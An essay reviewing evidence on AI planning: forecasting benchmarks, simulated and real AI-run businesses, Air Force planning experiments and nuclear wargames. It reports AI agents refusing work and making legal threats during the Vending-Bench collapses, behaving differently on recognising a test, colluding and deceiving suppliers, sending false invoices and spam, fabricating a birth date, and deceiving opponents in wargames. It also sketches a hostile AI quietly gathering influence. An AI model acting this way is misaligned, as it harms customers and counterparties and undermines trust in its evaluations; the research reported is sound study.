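Several replies accepted that foresight has limits but denied that this protects people, because in a contest a planner only has to see further than its opponent. One reader suggested that predicting the weather a single day further ahead could have a major effect on a military campaign. If errors double every three days, halving the starting error always adds three days to a forecast, however accurate it already is. If the Danish company can forecast 18 days ahead and its Polish rival 15, the Danes can book the one dry weekend in May for an outdoor sale before the rival knows about it, even though neither can see two years ahead.

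Plans can also change along the way. Another reader described an agent that writes a long-term plan, carries out only the first step and then writes a new plan, much as FLARE did in the link-following experiments. The company could rent a warehouse for six months, see how the bicycles sell and decide again. It would then only need to predict as far as the next decision it can't undo. Christiano made the related point that most elaborate planning consists of short pieces of reasoning about distant questions. An AI could learn to do this reasoning well from short tasks.

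Revising plans helps both firms, however. If frequent correction makes distant foresight less important, an AI could gain less from having more foresight. The AI-run firm would gain most where its rival reacts slowly or where a decision is hard to reverse, such as signing a ten-year lease.

Small advantages also add up. If one side wins each contest with probability *p*, and the contests are independent, its chance of winning most of *n* contests (with *n* odd) is the sum of

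C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

over every *k* greater than *n* ÷ 2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* contests it wins. For a side that wins 55% of single contests, this gives:

| Number of contests | Chance of winning most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

An advantage that is barely noticeable in one negotiation could therefore decide a long rivalry. This favours planners that can take part in many contests at once, which software can do more easily than a board of directors.

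But independence is a strong assumption. If a recession decides all 101 contests together, they amount to little more than one contest, and the chance stays close to 55%. A side that stakes the whole company on each contest will probably not survive the first few. The opponent can also learn from early defeats or copy the method, so the 55% chance may not last. The arithmetic shows that a small advantage can be dangerous, but an AI would need many separate contests with limited stakes to exploit it.

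### Reinforcement learning since 2022

The most dated parts of the essay are about training. Barak and Edelman argued that the learning signal may shrink exponentially as the horizon grows. The formula that relates errors per step to success on long tasks applies here too. If each step has a 1% risk of leading to a dead end, and the reward comes only at the end, 37% of attempts at a 100-step task earn a reward. At 1,000 steps, only about one in 23,000 does, so the learner has almost no successes to learn from.

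In 2022 they could reasonably write that reinforcement learning had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. That is no longer true since o1 and DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero learned to reason through long written answers from a reward that came only at the end. The formula was right, but the risk of a fatal mistake at each step is not fixed. Learning from a vast amount of text lowers it, and further training lowers it again. At a risk of 0.1%, 37% of 1,000-step attempts succeed, which is plenty to learn from. As the risk falls, models can be trained on longer tasks. The growth in the time horizons METR measures fits this pattern.

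The essay also claimed that an AI trained on a short-term objective will not normally sacrifice anything now for a later benefit. After ten repetitions of "blah", the next word in a text is very likely to be "blah" too, so GPT-3 could have made its own text perfectly predictable by accepting a few bad guesses and then repeating "blah" forever. It did not, because training had rewarded it for predicting each word in human writing separately. Reasoning models, however, are rewarded for the whole answer, so training encourages early words that help only later. Their objective covers a whole task, though a task is still far shorter than a business strategy.

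Barak and Edelman were right that developers would gain a lot from training on short tasks. In the discussion, Barak predicted that an AI working on its own for a long time would work in stages whose progress people could follow, as a self-driving car might cross the United States one stretch at a time. This fairly describes harnesses such as SAGA, which has regular reviews and goals.

But training on short tasks can produce longer-range ability. Christiano noted that models trained only to predict the next word already understood a good deal about how events unfold over longer periods. Still, training has not removed the wait for real results, no matter how rarely the agent makes a fatal mistake.

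### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Forecasting is the best available test of whether people are already close to the limit of foresight. Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) quotes the reasoning behind Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think chess is unusual because human limitations matter so much there. In many other fields, they argue, chance makes much of the error unavoidable, and people are "essentially near that limit". They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

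The Brier score, the standard measure of forecasting accuracy, makes this more precise. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If an event's true probability is *q* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

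*q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)²

The first term is due to chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second comes from the forecaster's own error. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in effect, that trained people have already made the second term small.

A small difference in score can still be valuable. Suppose an election upset has a true probability of 30% and the best human forecasters say 40%. Their expected score is 0.22, and a perfect forecaster's is 0.21. If a betting market also says 40%, the perfect forecaster can pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if there is no upset. The ticket returns 70 cents on average, a profit of 17%. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the scores, and AI could still gain a useful strategic advantage.

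### Parity on ForecastBench

The most direct comparison comes from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It asks for the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have seen the answers in training. According to Epoch AI, the "market" questions come from prediction sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, while a program generates the "dataset" questions from data such as share prices. The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

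In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute collected human forecasts on 200 questions, and the experts clearly beat the best language model. In *How well can large language models predict the future*, the institute recalls a podcast in which the forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best people, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to need one or two. Cowen's guess now looks much closer.

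By spring 2026 the superforecasters' lead over LLMs was down to 0.017 Brier points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had scored 0.117, and a version of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later, so the lead equalled about one year of progress. The institute projected parity for November 2026, with a confidence interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

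Parity came a little early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, made by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

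The institute could not reject the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate (p = 0.41). The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A test that finds no difference doesn't prove there is none, but the institute says its results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

These results mostly cover short horizons. A system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after submission, and on a preliminary one once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, typically after ten days. In July, 17 entries on the preliminary board ranked above the superforecasters, but the questions behind such an early ranking must have resolved within days or weeks. Barak and Edelman's claim is about much longer periods. To test it, researchers would have to measure the gap between good and mediocre forecasters at a week, a year and five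 years, and see whether it shrinks.

### How solid is the parity?

Good Judgment disputes the result. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest, but some of its objections are good. Its *Not So Fast* criticises the institute for comparing improving AI systems with a fixed set of human forecasts from 2024. The people and the newest models answered entirely different questions, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments for the questions' difficulty. The institute acknowledges that these adjustments become less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

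Early leads can also disappear. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March, but only one did in April. At that time, superforecasters scored 0.039 on market questions and the best AI scored 0.059, an error about 50% larger. Only about three months later, Cassi's system passed the superforecasters on these questions. Either AI forecasting improved very quickly, or the rankings move a lot by chance.

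Superforecasters who took part raised two further problems in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data may matter more than judgement. Also, with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. If 20 slightly weaker systems each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 88%. But luck is a poor explanation for 17 systems ranking above people at once, unless the questions happened to suit all of them.

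Human and AI forecasters both see the current market price when they answer a market question, so they can copy it. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than copying the price would have, and that none demonstrably did better. Equal scores for the best people and the best systems on these questions may therefore be partly due to both staying close to the price. This gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because it suggests that there may be little left to gain on such questions.

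Earlier claims of parity had other weaknesses. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described its system as matching expert forecasters on ForecastBench. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that nobody had tested such claims rigorously enough to rule out noise or leakage, which occurs when a system searching for background information finds the answer. One system in the review scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111, but on two rounds of questions that had already resolved. Its test on live questions covered only 64 markets and compared it with market prices, not superforecasters.

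### Tournaments and trading

People and AI systems also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with about 50 questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. According to Astral Codex Ten, people took the first two places in the spring 2026 tournament, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer tournament, only two of the top ten humans from the spring were in the top ten again, along with two AI systems. Another strong AI had fallen to 40th. Fifty questions are too few to separate skill from luck at this level.

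On a longer-running Metaculus scale, Alexander estimates that the best AI systems stood at about 31 points in July 2026, against 36 for top professionals. If they kept gaining 0.9 points a month, as they had recently, they would catch up around the turn of the year. This estimate is less favourable to AI than ForecastBench, though it depends on an extrapolation and on an older guess about how much a good harness adds.

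Some AI systems have made a lot of money despite forecasting only about as well as the best people. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits and rivals had started using similar systems. Anecdotes like this leave out the people whose systems lost money, so they are poor evidence of average skill. But an AI could plausibly make this much without forecasting better than the best people, because it can bet on hundreds of mispriced markets a week, while a careful human can find and analyse only a few.

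The difference in cost is just as large. Alexander asked an AI from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections such as colds would halve by 2040. It consulted 212 sources and gave a 7% chance after five minutes, for $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Nobody will know for years whether any of them was right. A team of superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars, enough to buy more than a thousand of the AI's forecasts. A human chief executive with AI advisers could use AI forecasts to check every contract as easily as an AI-run firm could.

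So far, the evidence does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since AI has only roughly matched a group of trained people. *AI is Not Normal Technology* was therefore premature if it counted this prediction among those already falsified, though it may soon be right. By Alexander's test, Narayanan and Kapoor were probably right about the limit if AI stops improving once it reaches the level of the best people, and wrong if scores keep rising at the present rate. In July 2026 he expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

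### Predicting events and shaping them

Forecasting tests cover events that the forecaster is not trying to influence, but a strategist has to know what would happen after each possible action. If the Danish company cuts its prices, it will see how the Polish market leader responds but not what the leader would have done otherwise, so nobody can fully score a forecast that compares the two. Alexander notes that prediction markets work poorly for such questions for a similar reason, because traders can't settle a bet on what caused what. An AI will answer them anyway, but a good ForecastBench score is only indirect evidence that the answers are right.

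Acting can also make prediction less necessary. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather. The Danish company can't predict the exchange rate two years ahead, but it can sign a contract today that fixes the rate. One reply to Barak and Edelman applied this idea to a hostile AI. Because the future is hard to predict, such a system might not commit to any particular plan for taking over. It would gather money and influence, which are useful in almost any future, and wait for an opportunity. It might not need to plan better than people to do this.

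Edelman asked why an AI would be better at gathering money and influence than an organisation run by people with short-term AI tools, which could do so in the same way. If it wouldn't be, he suggested, the defences people use against one another, such as coordination and deterrence, might also work against the AI. This is a good answer as long as the tools are reliable, which Christiano doubted, and the AI doesn't have a large advantage in influencing people.

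Barak and Edelman are sceptical about that kind of influence. They write that anyone who has tried to take a bone from a dog knows that being much more intelligent helps only so much. A reader replied that a person is still far better at it than another dog would be, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something it likes more. Cicero outplayed people at Diplomacy despite being weak at persuasion, which is evidence that an AI can win without this skill, but we can infer little from it about newer models. Forecasting scores can't settle the matter either, because an AI might be no better than a superforecaster at predicting whether the Polish distributor will sign and still be much better at finding an offer that the distributor will accept.

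## AI agents running small businesses

A shop owner has to forecast what customers will want next month and negotiate good prices with suppliers. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on long-running work, built a small version of the AI-run firm in Barak and Edelman's thought experiment. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of one simulated vending machine. Each task is easy, but the agent has to keep doing all of them sensibly for months.

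### The simulated machine

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine, which has 12 slots. It looks up products with a search engine and orders them by email from wholesalers. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies. A second agent acts as a human helper who fills the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the main agent can skip to the next morning. It sees only about the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, but it can keep notes.

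A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash, plus any cash still in the machine, plus unsold stock at its wholesale price.

The simulation uses a formula to calculate what customers buy. Each product has a reference price, a normal number of daily sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The simulation then adjusts sales for the weekday, season, weather and variety on offer. For example, a hypothetical drink might have a reference price of $2, normal sales of ten a day and an elasticity of 1.5. Charging $2.20, which is 10% above the reference price, cuts sales by 15% to 8.5 a day. If the drink costs $1 wholesale, daily profit rises from $10 to $10.20, and changing the price again would not noticeably increase it. If the agent pays $1.40 wholesale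 instead, the highest possible daily profit is about $7. Negotiating with suppliers can therefore affect profit much more than fine-tuning prices.

### Profitable runs and strange collapses

Each model had five runs, and one person with no knowledge of the task played for five hours through a similar text interface.

| Player | Average final net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
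| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The person got through 67 simulated days, while Sonnet's runs lasted about 124 on average. Sonnet also gained more per day, roughly $14 compared with the person's $5, so the extra time alone doesn't explain its lead. It detected that sales rose at weekends, which the person missed. But the person was a single beginner, so the result is weak evidence of how Sonnet would compare with an experienced shopkeeper.

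Most of the collapses began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email. It told its helper to fill the machine, but the delivery came later in the day, so the helper reported an error. A person could have checked again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Sonnet instead decided that the business had failed and tried to close it. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, Sonnet reported a cybercrime to the FBI and refused to do any more work, although it still had most of its money. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had cheated it and threatened legal action with ever shorter deadlines, down to one second.

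Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.17) between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day it stopped selling, so a full memory was not the main cause of the collapses. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. The collapses look more like the effect Sinha and colleagues measured, in which mistakes in a model's record lead to further mistakes. One wrong belief about a delivery was enough to start the process.

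### A full year with dishonest suppliers

The second version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and scores the agent only on its final bank balance. Some suppliers now quote absurd prices, or make an attractive offer and then change the terms. Deliveries come late, reliable suppliers go out of business and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent must resist manipulation as well as stay coherent, but it has better tools for notes and reminders.

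The table combines the September 2026 scores with those that 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported in November.

| Model | Average balance after a year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, without the decline that ruined so many runs in 2025. They also find good prices, either by haggling persistently or by looking for better suppliers. Agents can now stay coherent for a simulated year, and the remaining differences between them come largely from how well they do business.

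AI agents still fall well short of a good human strategy. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that such a strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, nearly four times the best AI score. That figure is a calculation, and no person is reported to have earned it. Record AI scores have risen linearly, by $822 a month, whereas METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. At that rate, an AI would reach $63,000 in 2031, but the date is very rough because a model that found much cheaper suppliers could get there sooner.

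Models with better general ability have not reliably achieved better business results. Fable 5.2 shares the top of Epoch's index of AI ability but came only 12th on this test, and Opus 5.5 earned less than two older Claude models. As *AutoVend* (2026) points out, a final balance alone explains little about why an agent succeeded or failed. The records of Fable's runs show that it recognised the test and recalled details from the original paper, such as the elasticity assigned to each product. It then treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. In the drink example, that would cost it almost a third of its profit.

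Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the poor score, since Fable also had trouble keeping track of things. Fable's suspicions were partly correct, because the test includes dishonest suppliers. But a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test may run a real shop better or worse than its score suggests.

### Rivals that react

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus then matched the price, and Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to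 penalise Opus.

Suppose the three machines share 90 customers a day. Under the agreement, each sells 30 bottles and earns $19.50 a day. If Sol's lower price attracts every customer, Sol earns $57.60 a day. Once the others match it, all three earn $19.20, slightly less than before. Sol gains only until its rivals react, and it loses their trust for the rest of the year, but a planner that looks only one day ahead would still cut its price.

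Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes four arena games that the three newer models played in September. GPT-6 Sol won three of them, but competition from agents of similar ability reduced what every model earned. GPT-6 Sol's average balance was $10,530, 27% less than it earned alone. Grok 4.7 earned 25% less and Opus 5.5 earned 12% less.

This time the models did not collude, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Such behaviour raises the score if it works, since no court can order an agent to pay. A real supplier could sue or warn other suppliers, so the high balances may overstate how well these strategies would do in a real market.

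### Train now or earn now

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a labour market in which agents can improve their own skills, which an agent running a vending machine has little chance to do. The market works like a website for freelancers and runs for 100 rounds, with 16 jobs on offer in each. In each round, an agent can either bid for jobs or give up that round's income to train a skill. Each round of training closes a tenth of the gap between the agent's current skill and perfection, so seven rounds close about half of the original gap. Agents can't see their own skill levels or their rivals' bids, but everyone can see reputations.

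Apart from some random noise, the platform scores each bid as

reputation^0.6 × (price ÷ budget)^(−0.4)

An agent with a 50% higher reputation can charge 1.5^(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 1.84 times as much and still get the same score. So investing in a good reputation looks worthwhile, especially early on, when there are many rounds left to benefit from it.

The results were less tidy:

| Agent | Rounds spent training | Average winning price, as share of budget | Total earnings |
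|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.9% | 55% | $727 |
| GPT-5 | 1.9% | 74% | $703 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.9% | 87% | $587 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | 73% | $494 |
| Fixed "specialist" rule | 20.8% | 91% | $375 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 86% | $212 |

The model that never trained did worst, but the two highest earners hardly trained. Gemini spent 13% of its rounds on training and ended with a reputation of 3.36 stars, almost the same as GPT-OSS-120B's 3.34. One likely reason is that agents can also learn on the job. GPT-OSS-120B bid low and won over 90% of the time, so it got practice from paid work.

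The share of rounds spent training is a poor measure of foresight, because the best amount of training depends on the rules. Agents trained more when the platform paid them according to the quality of their work. They undercut one another and trained less when it published the previous round's winning prices.

Chiu and colleagues also tested planning more directly, using a prompt that made agents reason about their own skills, their rivals and their long-term plans. Agents with this prompt won 1.5 times the market share of agents that used the same model with standard prompts. The gain can't be credited to planning alone, since the prompt covered all three subjects, but it suggests that the models had strategic ability they weren't using.

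The simulation also shows how an AI with a small advantage could take over a market. Software can run many copies at once, so it can take on more jobs than even a good human freelancer. When all jobs required the same skill, inequality between agents was high, with a Gini coefficient of 0.70 (0 means equal shares, and values near 1 mean one agent gets almost everything). With 64 kinds of job, the coefficient fell to 0.24, because different agents could lead in different specialities.

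### Claude's shop at Anthropic

Anthropic saw a real shop as the logical next step after Vending-Bench. In Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the first version, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their cost.

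In the second phase, Anthropic switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius customer records, better search and stock-keeping tools, and two AI colleagues: a chief executive named Seymour Cash and an agent for branded merchandise. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The business expanded to New York and London, but it still couldn't reliably make a profit on some of its most popular items. People could still manipulate Claudius, and the business ran into legal problems.

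*Project Vend*, a summary of Anthropic's account, reports that procedures and price checks helped more than putting pressure on the agent. This makes sense, because a rule requiring Claudius to look up the cost before quoting a price would have prevented most of the loss on the cubes, however persuasive the customer. But Anthropic changed the model, tools and procedures during the same period, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. Without an ablation like the one for SAGA, the shop's profits are weak evidence that the newer Claude models had become better at business, because some of the good judgement came from the people who wrote the procedures.

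### Real businesses in 2026

Companies have since given agents more freedom. Andon Labs gave an agent named Mona a café in Stockholm, with a lease, a budget and full authority to run it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported that business was booming after two weeks, though a café run by an AI attracts curious visitors whether or not it is well managed.

Two trials by Bottleneck Labs went badly. In one, described in *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours. It made several useful changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue, and the trial lost $447.

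In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven AI models $300 and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 worth of invoices for work it hadn't done, which the researchers immediately voided. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to stay idle for most of the trial, one for more than 40 hours in a row. By contrast, other tests had models run simulated vending machines steadily for a year, though not all of the models were the same. A vending machine comes with a location and passing customers, whereas these agents had to find customers themselves.

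Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had newer models invent their own businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three models each started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 per business, a bank account and a way to take payments. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
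|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, and Astra came first by spending very little. It turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. Ranking by profit after three days favours low spending, since a human founder would usually also spend money on advertising before earning any. No people ran businesses under the same conditions, so the trial doesn't measure how far the models were behind human founders.

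Faisal gives one human benchmark. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Fable's five businesses cost $1,711 in total, excluding the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs didn't publish. With the same clicks and a 4% rate, they would have brought in about $1,640, almost enough to cover the $1,711. In Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial, running the model cost about $400 per agent. A similar amount for each of Fable's businesses would have added about $2,000 to its losses.

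The agents also had trouble with rules written for people. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. When sign-up forms required a date of birth, Neon twice made one up, while Fable refused to enter a false one. An agent that had to sign a lease or hire staff in Poland would run into this problem much more often, however good its strategy was.

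## Military planning and simulated crises

The business trials mostly compared AI agents with one another, and *Vending-Bench*'s only human player was a beginner. Military staffs are a harder standard because they plan professionally, against opponents who try to wreck their plans. The US Air Force has compared its planners with software, and researchers have tested language models in simulated crises. The United States also used AI targeting in a war in 2026.

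### How a staff compares plans

A course of action is one possible way to carry out a mission. Suppose a commander wants a bomber to destroy a missile depot within three days. The bomber could fly directly over land, which is quick but requires other aircraft to suppress the air defences. It could also go round by sea, which avoids the defences but requires refuelling in the air. The staff works out the timing, fuel and support for each option, considers how the enemy might respond, and compares the risks. The commander picks one and may keep the other in reserve.

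Having more plans to choose from helps only if the commander can recognise the good ones. If one plan in ten is excellent, a set of three contains at least one excellent plan 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), and a set of thirty contains one 96% of the time. But a commander who can't tell which plans are excellent will pick an excellent one only 10% of the time in either case. Even a long run of excellent raids can fail to win a war if destroying the targets doesn't make the enemy give in.

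### The DASH experiments

In April 2025 the Air Force began a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each one, software developers build planning tools alongside the military personnel who would use them. In the first sprint, battle managers ran a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov. That order favours the prototypes, since people tend to do better the second time.

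The second sprint, in July 2025, covered the narrow task of choosing the best available weapon for a target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that software answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with about the same accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At one minute each, an officer would need five hours to read the solutions to a single problem. Only 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, though the Air Force thought a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%.

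The third sprint, in September 2025, tested whole courses of action, such as planning a long-range strike or moving aircraft to another base. Seven teams of developers, six of them from industry, worked with American, British and Canadian operators. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives these results:

| | Time to produce courses of action | Share judged viable and tactically valid |
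|---|---|---|
| People | about 19 minutes | 48% |
| Software | under 1 minute | 97% (best tool) |

The comparison is between the best tool and people in general, and the account gives no scores for the other tools. The Air Force was developing the system and also judged the plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the project, described further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately stressed the operators and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people often forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all this material so its software could read it.

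The software had no experience of joint operations either, so using unfamiliar problems was not entirely unfair. However, their unfamiliarity makes 48% a poor estimate of what an experienced staff achieves on familiar work. One operator called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" that gave people a starting point.

The experiment also tested only the production of courses of action, which is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for turning a problem into an executable plan. If software got each step right 97% of the time, and errors were independent, it would get all 13 right only 67% of the time. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

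In May 2026 the Air Force linked three steps: identifying what is out there, matching weapons or other capabilities to it, and producing courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports a captain's statement that the team could now complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take. A later sprint turned to ambiguous problems and game theory, which is closer to strategy, but Henley's account of it in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for the quality of the plans.

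These results don't show whether AI can plan a long campaign. The scores measure each plan as a proposal for an hour-long problem, and don't account for how a thinking opponent would respond over the following weeks. The closest figure for larger plans comes from Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, which advertises a 36% cut in planning time at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. Scale AI sells the agents, and the figure measures only speed. The saving is also much smaller than in DASH, perhaps because discussion and approval take up more of the time in large plans.

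### National security experts against older models

Simulated crises test the choice between options more directly. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams played American officials in a confrontation with China near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then planned what to do after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately.

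GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts this way on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. The models were more aggressive than the experts in some respects. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the new weapon select targets. When a model wrote out a discussion among six officials, the officials agreed with one another in what the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing all the officials as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

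The game has no best answer, so a model that disagreed with the experts didn't necessarily make worse choices. The models are also long out of date. But the artificial agreement suggests a lasting problem for staffs that use one model to play several advisers, because the advisers may all miss the same flaw.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and let them play against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model worked through three stages:

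1. It assessed the situation, how far it could trust the opponent's statements, and how well each side understood the other.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match.

Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities, and could see how the opponent's recent actions had compared with its announcements. Payne gave each option a hidden number from −95 to 1,000 and used these numbers to measure how far off the models' predictions were.

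| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 points |

(The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.)

Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, which built trust. At the middle and upper levels of escalation, it exceeded its announced actions 60 to 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this pattern in the record but did not adapt to it. Cicero was weak at deceiving people, but the comparison is limited because Claude only had to deceive other models.

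GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that its opponents began to ignore its threats. With a deadline, it escalated sharply when it faced defeat. In one game it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stick to conventional weapons. GPT-5.2 then chose a series of battlefield nuclear strikes. Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation for restraint, but says it may not have been intentional. Either way, Gemini's prediction failed because it was based on GPT-5.2's past behaviour, and the approaching deadline had changed GPT-5.2's incentives.

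Payne counted battlefield nuclear weapons use in 95% of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

### Did the game make the models aggressive?

A game counts towards the 95% figure if it includes at least one choice at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, so the figure can be high even if such choices were uncommon. An average game had about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each had an independent 9% chance of being at or above that level, about 95% of games would include at least one. Payne's category also includes some threats, because the scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a strike on a battlefield.

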